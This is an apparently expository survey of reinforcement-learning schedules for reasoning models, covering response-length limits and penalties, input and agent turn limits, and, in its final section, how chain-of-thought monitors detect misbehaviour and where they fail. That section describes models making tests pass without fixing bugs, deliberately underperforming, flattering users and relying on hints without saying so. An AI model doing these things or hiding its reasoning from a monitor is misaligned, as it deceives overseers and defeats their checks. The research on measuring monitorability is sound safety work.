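*FastCuRL* raised the limit for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model from 8K to 16K to 24K, then lowered it to 16K. It also varied the prompt length of the problems between stages, on the assumption that longer questions need longer answers. The 8K stage used problems with short prompts, the 24K stage used problems with long prompts, and both 16K stages used the full set.

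The researchers tested several limits for the fourth stage from one checkpoint, with the other settings the same. They then did this again for a fifth stage, starting from the best result. The scores average five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting checkpoint | 8K next | 16K next | 24K next | 32K next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 8K, 16K, 24K (55.0%) | – | 57.5% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| After 8K, 16K, 24K, 16K (57.5%) | 53.5% | 56.7% | 55.6% | – |

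The clearest result is the drop in score at 8K. A limit of 16K gave the best score both times, but only by about a point over the longer limits. Every version of the fifth stage also left the model worse than it was after the fourth.

Responses averaged between 6,000 and 7,000 tokens at the end of the 24K stage, so a typical response still fit well within a 16K limit. The lower limit mainly affected the longest responses, which were often repetitive, according to the paper. In separate runs, entropy fell quickly at 4K, 8K and 12K but stabilized at 16K, 20K and 24K. These entropy results are a reason to avoid very low limits, but they do not explain why 16K beat 24K.

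The penalty for departing from a reference model and the bonus for varied output mattered more than the limit. In another fifth stage at 16K, the researchers removed the penalty and nearly all of the bonus, and the average rose to 60.0%. Removing the rest of the bonus and training for longer raised it to 61.6%.

The best limit also depends on the model and the length of training. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* compared limits of 4K, 8K and 16K for Llama-3.1-8B, using the same number of training samples and a reward that varied with length. The 8K run did best. The paper suggests that a model needs more training to learn to use a 16K window, so the 16K run might have done best with longer training.

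### ProRL's return to 8K

NVIDIA's ProRL project trained the same R1-Distill model for far longer, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive runs, the first seven with an 8K limit. Unlike DeepScaleR, the team chose not to raise the limit after the first run, and scores kept improving while response length stayed fairly stable.

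Response length still changed several times under the fixed limit. In the third run, it rose suddenly because the model repeated answers without ending its response. The researchers penalized responses that failed to end properly, which shortened responses modestly. When they later raised the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32, both length and scores rose. The final run raised the limit to 16K and returned to 16 rollouts. The model adapted quickly, but *Scaling Up RL* reports only marginal gains on hard mathematics such as AIME and larger gains in other subjects.

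Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed this with ProRL v2, which returned to 8K and added a length penalty that switched on and off. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives the length term as

η_min + 0.5 × (η_max − η_min) × [1 + cos(πt/T)]

where t is the response length, T is the limit, and η_max and η_min are the values for the shortest and longest responses. The curve is steepest in the middle. With an 8K limit, growing from 3,000 to 5,000 tokens costs 38% of the full range, while growing from 0 to 2,000 costs 15%.

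In NVIDIA's example, the penalty is on for 100 updates and off for the next 500. The pauses are meant to keep the model from getting stuck at short lengths.

Overall accuracy improved after the return to 8K. However, He, Qu and colleagues list ProRL v2 as the earlier model trained for 1,000 more steps, and ProRL v2 also normalized advantages differently. No comparison run continued at 16K for those steps, so the improvement shows that the lower limit did not stop progress but leaves open whether it helped.

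### A limit compared with a length penalty

Unlike a limit, a length penalty can give a higher reward to the shorter of two correct responses even when both fit within the limit. DAPO's soft penalty does this only when the longer response is near the limit.

The penalty in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each response with the others for the same prompt. For a response of length l_i, in a group whose shortest and longest responses have lengths l_min and l_max, it computes

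λ_i = 0.5 − (l_i − l_min)/(l_max − l_min)

A correct response receives λ_i in addition to its ordinary reward. A wrong response receives λ_i only if λ_i is negative, and 0 otherwise. If all the lengths are equal, the term is 0.

Take the earlier group of eight rollouts, with five correct at 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, and suppose that the three wrong ones use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000. The total rewards, before GRPO turns them into advantages, are:

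| Rollout | 8K limit | 16K limit | 16K limit with Kimi's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.38 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The penalty scores every correct answer above every wrong one, which the 8K limit does not. But if every rollout in a group fits the limit and is wrong, the plain reward gives no signal, while the penalty scores the shorter ones higher. Early in training on hard problems, many updates could therefore teach the model only to write less.

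The formula also depends on relative length. If eight correct responses range from 4,000 to 4,010 tokens, the shortest still earns a full point more than the longest. This 10-token difference has the same effect as the 8,000-token difference in the table.

### Penalties that start late

Moonshot AI applied its length penalty only after a stage of ordinary reinforcement learning, because using it early could harm training. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tried it from the first training step on logic puzzles. Responses quickly became very short and less varied, and accuracy became unstable.

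Waiting avoids this but saves nothing during the main run, which still generates long responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore designed a "lazy" penalty for use within that run. It changes Kimi's formula in three ways:

- Only correct responses receive the length term, and only they determine l_min and l_max.
- Correct responses within a set distance of the shortest correct one (200 tokens for the puzzles) all receive the same bonus of 0.5.
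- The length term applies only while accuracy on the current batch is close to the best so far, within 5 percentage points for the puzzles.

In the group of eight, the wrong 12,000-token response would receive 0 instead of −0.50. A group with no correct answers would give no length signal.

The accuracy condition can be met while accuracy is still rising. If the best batch so far scored 60%, the penalty applies whenever the current batch scores at least 55%. In practice, the penalty was often off early in training and applied more consistently later.

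The table compares the methods on logic puzzles and on five mathematics benchmarks, the latter using DeepScaleR's training recipe. For the late penalty, the training length covers only the main run, so its full cost was higher:

| Task | Penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens during training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | None | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Puzzles | Kimi's, in a later stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
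| Puzzles | Lazy | 93% | 889 | 535 |
| Mathematics | None | 47.2% | 2,523 | 3,072 |
| Mathematics | Kimi's, in a later stage | 46.8% | 2,523 | 1,678 |
| Mathematics | Lazy | 48.0% | 1,692 | 1,700 |

The lazy penalty cut tokens during training by 40% on puzzles and 33% on mathematics. The large gain in accuracy on puzzles did not recur elsewhere. With two other mathematics recipes, accuracy changed by −0.1 and +1.7 points. Every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests one attempt per problem, so small differences in these averages mean little.

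Tests on the puzzles support each restriction. Limiting the penalty to correct responses prevented the worst of the collapse. Removing the allowance for small differences in length produced the shortest responses but lowered accuracy. Accuracy was similar across allowances of 100 to 300 tokens. Loosening the accuracy condition until the penalty was always on also shortened responses but lowered accuracy somewhat.

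Yuan and colleagues also report that their method beat ThinkPrune. But they ran ThinkPrune with a single limit and a cosine-shaped reward, so the result does not apply to the schedule that tightens from 4K to 2K.

### A target length in the prompt

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) lets the user choose the response length. It trains DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview on prompts that end with an instruction to think for a given number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below the target, so missing by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. Average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other subjects, though individual responses could miss by more. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. Users don't need a separate model for each length, but they have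 to guess how much reasoning a problem needs.

### What the order changes

The last stage strongly influences how long the final model's responses are, but the order of the stages may also affect how accurate the model is at a given length. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview had already trained at 8K, 16K and 24K before Hou and colleagues lowered its limit to 2K. It finished with 63.2% accuracy and 3,370 tokens per response. The R1-Distill model it came from went through the same tightening without the earlier stages and finished with 57.4% and 3,574 tokens. DeepScaleR therefore kept most of the accuracy it had gained from the longer training. But it had also received about 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, so the gap of almost 6 points does not show that extending first is better than compressing first.

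None of these studies trained one model in both orders with equal compute. *ThinkPrune* and *Train Long, Think Short* compare a tightening schedule against a fixed low limit or target, and *FastCuRL* compares different next steps from a shared checkpoint. Reversing the stages while keeping the same number of steps would not equalize compute, because the model writes longer responses in a 24K stage if it has not already learned to be brief in an 8K stage.

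## Limits on input length and on the number of agent turns

Some developers use stages to raise the limit on a model's input length or on the number of actions an agent may take. These limits affect training differently from a limit on response length.

The developer controls the length of the input, unlike the length of the response, which depends on the model. If a task comes with 20,000 tokens of documents and the input limit is 16K, the developer must drop either the task or some of the documents. This changes which prompts the reward is averaged over, but no rollout loses reward for the length of its input, so the limit does not push the model to write less.

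The main risk of a short input limit is that the passage containing the answer does not fit, so the model can only guess. Usually every rollout then scores 0 and the group gives no training signal, but a lucky guess would be reinforced. If the developer removes only irrelevant passages, a short limit produces an easier version of the same task.

### Software repair in Nemotron-Cascade

After training Nemotron-Cascade on mathematics and programming contests, Wang and colleagues trained it to repair bugs in real software. The model received a description of the problem and the contents of several source files, then wrote a patch. The reward was usually a second language model's estimate of the probability that the patch matched a human-written fix, so training did not require running any code.

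The input limit was 16K tokens until the reward stopped improving, then rose to 24K, while the response limit stayed at 16K. Every prompt included the files that needed changing, and some also included irrelevant files, up to a total of five. Raising the input limit therefore made room for more irrelevant files and for tasks with longer source files, but it did not supply needed information that shorter prompts had left out.

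Wang and colleagues report that the model learned more slowly and ended up worse when training started at 24K, though they give no figures. They think the model at first struggled to combine information across such long inputs. Its earlier fine-tuning had used at most 32K tokens for the prompt and response together. A 16K input with a 16K response just fits within that limit, but a 24K input brings the total to 40K. The first stage may have helped by teaching the task at lengths the model could already handle.

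They also trained an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model under several fixed input limits. The table gives the share of issues it resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, averaged over four attempts:

| Input limit in training | Given the correct files | Given four files found by a search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| 16K | 44.0% | 41.6% |
| 24K | 43.0% | 42.3% |
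| 32K | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| 40K | 42.8% | 41.5% |

When the model worked with files from a search, accuracy rose slightly with the input limit used in training, up to 32K. There was no such trend when the model received the correct files, so training on longer inputs may mainly have taught it to cope with irrelevant files. The differences between limits are only about a point.

This model improved even when it started at 24K or 32K, so it did not need a 16K stage to learn the task. However, the comparison did not include a staged run. Wang and colleagues also recommend the shorter first stage particularly for their 8-billion-parameter models, which handle long inputs less well.

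### Schedules for long documents

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents. The model first quotes the relevant passages, then summarises them, then answers, and the reward covers all three steps. They trained with GRPO, raising the input limit from 32K tokens to 64K and then 128K while keeping the output limit at about 2,000 tokens.

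About 55% of the training examples were no longer than 32K tokens, and about 26% were longer than 64K. Each increase in the input-length limit therefore added new documents, which probably also made the tasks harder.

Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 29.2 to 32.6. Xia and colleagues did not compare the schedule with a fixed 128K limit, so the gain could have come entirely from the training rather than the schedule. Their starting models were versions of Qwen2.5 designed for inputs of up to a million tokens, so they had less need for a gradual increase in the limit than Nemotron-Cascade did.

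The same experiments show that longer inputs do not always require longer responses. With inputs of up to 128K tokens, raising the response limit at evaluation from 4K to 16K added less than a point to the 14-billion-parameter model's score. The same change raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons at length before it answers, from 22.4 to 43.7, taking it from well below the smaller model to well above it.

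Wan and colleagues had already raised the input length during reinforcement learning in QwenLong-L1, published in May 2025. Xia and colleagues tested its 32-billion-parameter version with a 4K response limit, and it scored 27.6. This score is weak evidence about either schedule, because the models also differed in their starting points, training data and answer format.

*Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed input limits of 20K, 40K and 60K on two versions of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy rose with each increase, most clearly on questions that required combining facts from several documents. A small model can therefore learn from long inputs without a shorter first stage. The training questions may have helped, since Peng and colleagues kept only those that a similar model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts.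 They did not test a staged schedule.

### Turn limits for web agents

In each turn, an agent writes some reasoning and an action, such as a click or a search, and the environment returns the result. Developers limit the number of turns in an episode, which is one attempt at a task. If the agent reaches the limit without finishing, it usually scores 0, as a truncated response does. But a turn limit also prevents the agent from seeing what its later actions would have found.

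In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) first measured how much extra turns help an agent without any training. They used Gemma 3 12B as a web agent and prompted it to check its work whenever it declared a task finished. Its success rate on a sample of tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites, rose from 23% to at least 28%. Using similar compute for longer reasoning in each turn, or for choosing among several sampled actions, raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points.

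They then trained the agent under fixed limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns. With 5 turns, it learned quickly but later lost accuracy, and it often stopped too soon in tests that allowed 30 turns. With 20 turns, it learned slowly. Successful episodes contained aimless actions, such as trying random links, and training at first reinforced these along with the useful ones.

The researchers designed their schedule to avoid both problems. They considered two rules for the limit in training round i, each with a maximum of 30 turns:

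- additive: 10 + i
- multiplicative: 10 × i

Over ten rounds, the additive turn limit rises from 11 to 20, while the multiplicative limit reaches 30 in the third round and stays there. The multiplicative rule had a higher success rate, 32.3% compared with 29.5%, but the difference is less than two tasks out of 62, and the additive run never reached 30 turns.

Larger experiments compared the multiplicative schedule with fixed limits. WebVoyager consists of tasks on live websites:

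| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 turns | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 turns | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Under the fixed limit of 30 turns, the agent began exploring aimlessly and did worse on WebVoyager than before training. Under the fixed limit of 10, its episodes kept getting shorter. With the rising limit, episodes shortened at first, then lengthened as the agent learned to go back and try other pages.

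The extra exploration did not help everywhere. On GitHub tasks, the agent trained with the rising limit succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained with 10 turns. Shen and colleagues found that the rising-limit agent sometimes left a site to search the web when the site's own filters would have worked better.

Their method trains the agent to imitate successful episodes and discards the rest, so training does not make the actions in an unfinished episode less likely. A short limit still favours quick solutions, because only episodes that succeed within it enter the training data.

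### ScalingInter-RL

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced ScalingInter-RL in *AgentGym-RL*. This schedule raises the limit on agent turns at regular intervals during training. They used it with GRPO, which does penalize failed episodes. In their early experiments, starting with a high limit led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and eventually to a collapse in performance. Keeping the limit low prevented the agent from learning more varied strategies.

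On a task that requires searching for information over several steps, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed with a fixed limit of 10 turns. With a fixed limit of 5, training was stable but levelled off. When the limit increased during training, the reward rose more slowly at first but finished highest.

Across five environments, the schedule improved a 7-billion-parameter model over ordinary GRPO:

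| Environment | Ordinary GRPO | ScalingInter-RL |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Information search | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 50.5% | 57.0% |

The paper's text gives 16% for ordinary GRPO on WebArena, but the scores for individual websites add up to 22%. Judging by the scores, the test set has about 50 WebArena tasks, so the schedule's advantage there is two tasks. Its consistent advantage across environments is better evidence than any single result.

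### Later tests of rising turn limits

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, tested both kinds of schedule on new tasks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps that the agent controls through code, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. All the runs used GRPO, including those with a version of the schedule from *Thinking vs. Doing*. The table gives average success rates for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes:

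| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| 15, 20, 30, then 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Adaptive | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The better fixed limit was 50 on AppWorld and 15 on BFCL. The steady increase, modelled on ScalingInter-RL, beat the better fixed limit in all four cases, by 1 to 5 points. The stepped schedule did worse than that limit in two of them, so a rising limit is not reliably better than a well-chosen fixed one.

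The fixed limits in the table may also be poor choices. In a separate experiment with fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns, the 7-billion-parameter model's performance levelled off between about 30 and 60 turns on AppWorld and between 20 and 50 on BFCL. The main comparison does not include a limit of 30, which falls within both ranges.

Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive method to stop raising the limit once extra turns no longer help. It finds the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful episodes finish, and adds 10 to get a target. After each training step, the limit moves a tenth of the way towards the target. If the limit is 50 and 90% of successes finish within 20 turns, the target is 30 and the limit falls to 48. Successful episodes cannot be longer than the current limit, so the limit can rise by at most one turn per step. On AppWorld with the larger model, the method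 used up to 25% fewer tokens per step than ordinary GRPO.

*Long-MDR* describes a turn limit that rises to 75 for agents that research questions using text and images. Each turn may involve a search or a web page. The schedule is meant to prevent a weak agent from continuing for dozens of turns after it has stopped making progress, which uses a lot of compute and teaches it little.

A run that allowed up to 75 turns from the start did about as well early on as one that allowed 25, then got worse. The 75-turn run was also trained on a stronger model's judgments of its tokens, which the main run used only for a short warm-up. When entropy collapsed, the main run resumed from an earlier checkpoint with a stronger bonus for varied output. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the turn limit.

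### What carries over from response-length schedules

Like reasoning models, agents can keep behavior they learned under a short limit after the limit is raised. The agent trained with 5 turns stopped early when it had 30, much as Qwen3.5-4B kept its responses short after training at 8K. The limit at evaluation also affects which model looks better. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents had little advantage over their starting models when tests allowed few turns, and sometimes did worse. DeepCoder showed the same pattern when its evaluation limit was too low.

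The case against starting with a high limit is stronger for agents. Several reasoning models improved steadily under a high response limit, but a high turn limit left some agents worse than before training or caused their performance to collapse.

The starting models may explain part of this difference. Short response limits did lasting damage mainly to models that already reasoned at great length. The agent experiments by Shen, Xi and Zhang and their colleagues all began with general-purpose models that had not been trained on long episodes, so the experiments do not show whether a low turn limit would harm an agent that already works well over many turns.

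A turn limit also doesn't cap how much the agent writes in each turn. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, the agent took more turns as the limit rose but wrote less reasoning in each. Developers who want to control training costs therefore need to track tokens as well as turns.

Input schedules have less in common with response-length schedules. An overlong input does not produce a truncated answer to penalize or filter out, and the truncation rate does not show when to raise the input limit. Wang and colleagues instead raised the limit when reward plateaued. As with response-length schedules, though, the tasks often get harder when the limit rises.

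## Response length and how well a monitor can read the reasoning

Developers read chains of thought because a model's actions do not always show why it took them. If a coding agent reports that all the tests pass, its chain of thought may reveal whether it fixed the bug or made them pass without fixing it. The reader is often a second language model, called a monitor. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI uses monitors to catch cheating and other misbehaviour in its frontier models and internal agents. Limiting how much the model writes could also limit the evidence the monitor gets.

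### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects what led to the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour from the text, such as whether the model relied on a hint.

A chain of thought can be legible but unfaithful. A model might adopt a diagnosis because the patient suggested it, then write a clear clinical argument that never mentions the suggestion. Guan and colleagues also describe reasoning that is monitorable without being completely faithful. A model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing or if the monitor cannot understand it, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

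Readable reasoning can also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reach correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid written steps, especially on harder ones.

Legibility is easy to mismeasure. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek-R1 often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into its reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the test on a different company's servers and found almost none of this. The grading model gave 35% of the original responses an illegibility score of 5 or more, compared with 0.5% of the new ones. R1 also answered more questions correctly in the rerun, which suggests the first company had set the model up badly. The original author found the rerun convincing.

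### Three kinds of test

OpenAI published the main study of monitorability, *Monitoring Monitorability*, in December 2025, and it appeared at ICML in 2026. It uses 13 evaluations of three kinds.

Intervention tests change something in the prompt and measure whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, researchers might add a hint that points to a particular answer, and run each question with and without it to measure how much the hint changes the model's answers.

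Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions. Experts list the theorems each solution needs. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of those solutions in the model's reasoning.

Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the task's tests, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to detect this cheating from the model's reasoning.

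Some tests involve no misbehaviour. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the study, explains that these tests will remain useful if better-behaved models rarely cheat or deceive, although it is unclear how well the tests predict failures in real use.

### The metric

The study scores monitorability with a metric called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

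The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it does not flag a case that lacks the property.

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs. The monitor flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest runs. It therefore catches 0.80 of the cheating runs and clears 0.90 of the honest ones, and its score is the product, 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right in 80% of runs but score 0, and one that flips a coin would score about 0.25.

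Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, set out the calculation. Let p₁ be the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. The hint must account for at least this fraction of the hinted answers:

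R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The true positive rate is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for responses to prompts without the hint and one for responses to prompts with the hint in which the model gave another answer.

If p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 10%, R is 0.8. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers then has a true positive rate of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If its two true negative rates are 0.95 and 0.90, their geometric mean is 0.92 and the score is 0.69.

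### Longer reasoning in finished models

The study tested four OpenAI reasoning models (o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking) and three models from other developers that show their full reasoning (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model). Most were fairly easy to monitor. Scores were very low on one test, which checks whether a monitor can tell when a model is agreeing with the user to please them. The test asks whether the person telling a personal anecdote was in the wrong.

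In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. They also did better when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI varied the length of reasoning mainly through reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, after training is finished.

The researchers gave each model the same tasks at every effort level, so harder tasks cannot explain the overall trend. The set of scored cases can still change, because testing whether the monitor notices cheating or hint-following requires cases where the model did so, and a model may do so more often at one level than at another.

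Follow-up questions provide some evidence that the extra text itself helps. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This generally raised monitorability, especially at low effort, and repeating the question raised it further. Showing the monitor only the follow-up answer, without the reasoning, helped less. The model did not need the extra reasoning to solve the task, because it had already answered. But the question also directed the model to the property the monitor was looking for, which extra thinking time alone does not do.

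In separate work, OpenAI found that models have less control over what they write in their chains of thought when they think for longer, which may make it harder for them to deliberately hide something from a monitor. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between this kind of control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

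### Reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early in training, then changed little overall. Two runs are not enough to predict what would happen with much more training. OpenAI lists limits on time or tokens as a reason reinforcement learning might make models harder to monitor, but these runs did not isolate the effect of a length limit.

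To study model size, the researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. Larger models do more computation per token, so they may be able to solve more of a problem without writing out the steps.

The researchers ran each model at several effort levels and compared models at equal accuracy. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the accuracy of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation to answer.

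Suppose the computation needed for a response is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens, and that a model with 10 billion parameters writing 8,000 tokens is as accurate as one with 40 billion parameters writing 1,000. The smaller model then uses twice as much computation but gives the monitor eight times as much text.

OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax." It also uses the term for a small loss of capability. If the developer had instead used the extra computation to let the larger model reason more, the answers would usually have been slightly better but harder to monitor.

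OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The accuracy tests resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter to users if the smaller model writes many more tokens.

### The April 2026 release

In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test datasets and the code for calculating the metric, but withheld tests that use private or restricted data. It also added results from the full set of tests to its published safety reports for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

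The release also changed which cases count in intervention tests. The original study kept every question on which the hint appeared to have an effect, even if the difference was due to chance. Suppose a hint has no real effect, but the model happens to give the hinted answer in 4 of 30 responses with the hint and 2 of 30 without it. R is then 0.5, so under the metric the monitor should flag at least half of the hinted answers. A monitor that correctly flags none of them scores 0.

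The new method uses 60% of the responses to each question to check that the effect is larger than chance would usually produce, then calculates the score from the other 40%. Using separate responses prevents a lucky result in the first group from inflating the estimated effect in the second.

This corrected one result about reinforcement learning. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in training on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped underperforming on purpose by then, so most of the remaining cases were noise. With the new method, too few cases qualified after about 600 steps to report a score. The original response-length results also used the old method, so similar noise could have affected their intervention tests.

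### A higher training limit with lower monitorability

Raising the reasoning effort changes how much a finished model writes without changing its weights, whereas a length limit during training affects the weights because it determines which responses earn a reward. Raising that limit may therefore not have the same effect as raising the effort, and the one direct comparison found opposite effects.

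Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on mathematics for 400 steps under three length limits. The table gives g-mean² on questions with misleading hints:

| Length limit in training | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

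Monitorability fell as the limit rose, even though accuracy improved slightly. Code accounted for more than half of the drop, while the score on general questions barely changed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a higher limit encourages rambling or repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor.

Less varied output, or lower entropy, could also explain the result. Elsewhere in the study, checkpoints with lower entropy were usually easier to monitor, and in the *FastCuRL* experiments entropy fell quickly under short limits. Xiong and colleagues did not report entropy for the three length limits, so this explanation remains a guess.

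The comparison covers one small model, apparently with one run per limit. All three limits are short for a model that initially averages more than 10,000 tokens on contest problems. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of raising the limit from 8K to 24K, or of training one model under several limits in turn.

The choice of training problems made a bigger difference. With the limit fixed at 4,096 tokens, average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 on a mixed set and 0.21 on hard ones. Many staged recipes add harder problems when they raise the limit, so a fall in monitorability at that point could come from the harder problems rather than the higher limit.

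The model's reasoning was also less monitorable on harder test questions. Scores fell as logic puzzles became larger and were lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that when a model cannot work out an answer, it may rely on the hint without saying so. A hard task can therefore make a model write more without giving the monitor more useful evidence.

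### Shorter reasoning after training

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared models before and after training. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on contest mathematics, using three methods described earlier: ThinkPrune's hard limit (3,000 or 4,000 tokens), L1's target length, and Kimi's length penalty relative to other responses.

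They measured faithfulness by asking other language models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question. In one task, the two questions might describe patients who differ only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that disappears when they can read the chain of thought for the original question. For the original Qwen3-8B, reading the chain of thought raised the predictors' accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. This removed 9.5 of the 31.7 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%.

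Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation can make it fully predictable. The hard limit reduced faithfulness relatively little. It shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without lowering their faithfulness, but Qwen3-4B's score fell from 32.7% to 29.0%.

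Monitorability held up better. On tests of whether a model tailors its advice to the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

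These losses depended more on how much shorter the reasoning had become relative to the starting model than on the number of tokens. Olmo3-7B trained with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with the hard limit, but it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. An 8K stage could therefore be riskier for a model that normally writes 20,000 tokens than for one that writes 9,000, although Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test limits that high.

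These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues, who compared trained models with one another. Moderate shortening may remove mostly repetition, while severe shortening also removes the sentences a monitor needs.

### Whether weaker models can follow long reasoning

A monitor may be much less capable than the model it checks. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful reasoning is to a weaker model. They gave two small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem correctly. The study covered about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models.

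Longer reasoning tended to be more useful (correlation 0.68). Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote some of the longest responses, ranked first of 12 models for usefulness, while GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, wrote fairly concisely and ranked 11th. Length did not fully explain the rankings, which stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for it.

Roytburg and colleagues also inserted errors into the reasoning and asked small monitors to judge whether it was correct, since finding a mistake in a solution is different from finishing it. On mathematics, models whose reasoning was more useful to weak readers were also easier to check. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The small monitors probably lacked the scientific knowledge to recognise a false statement, however full the explanation.

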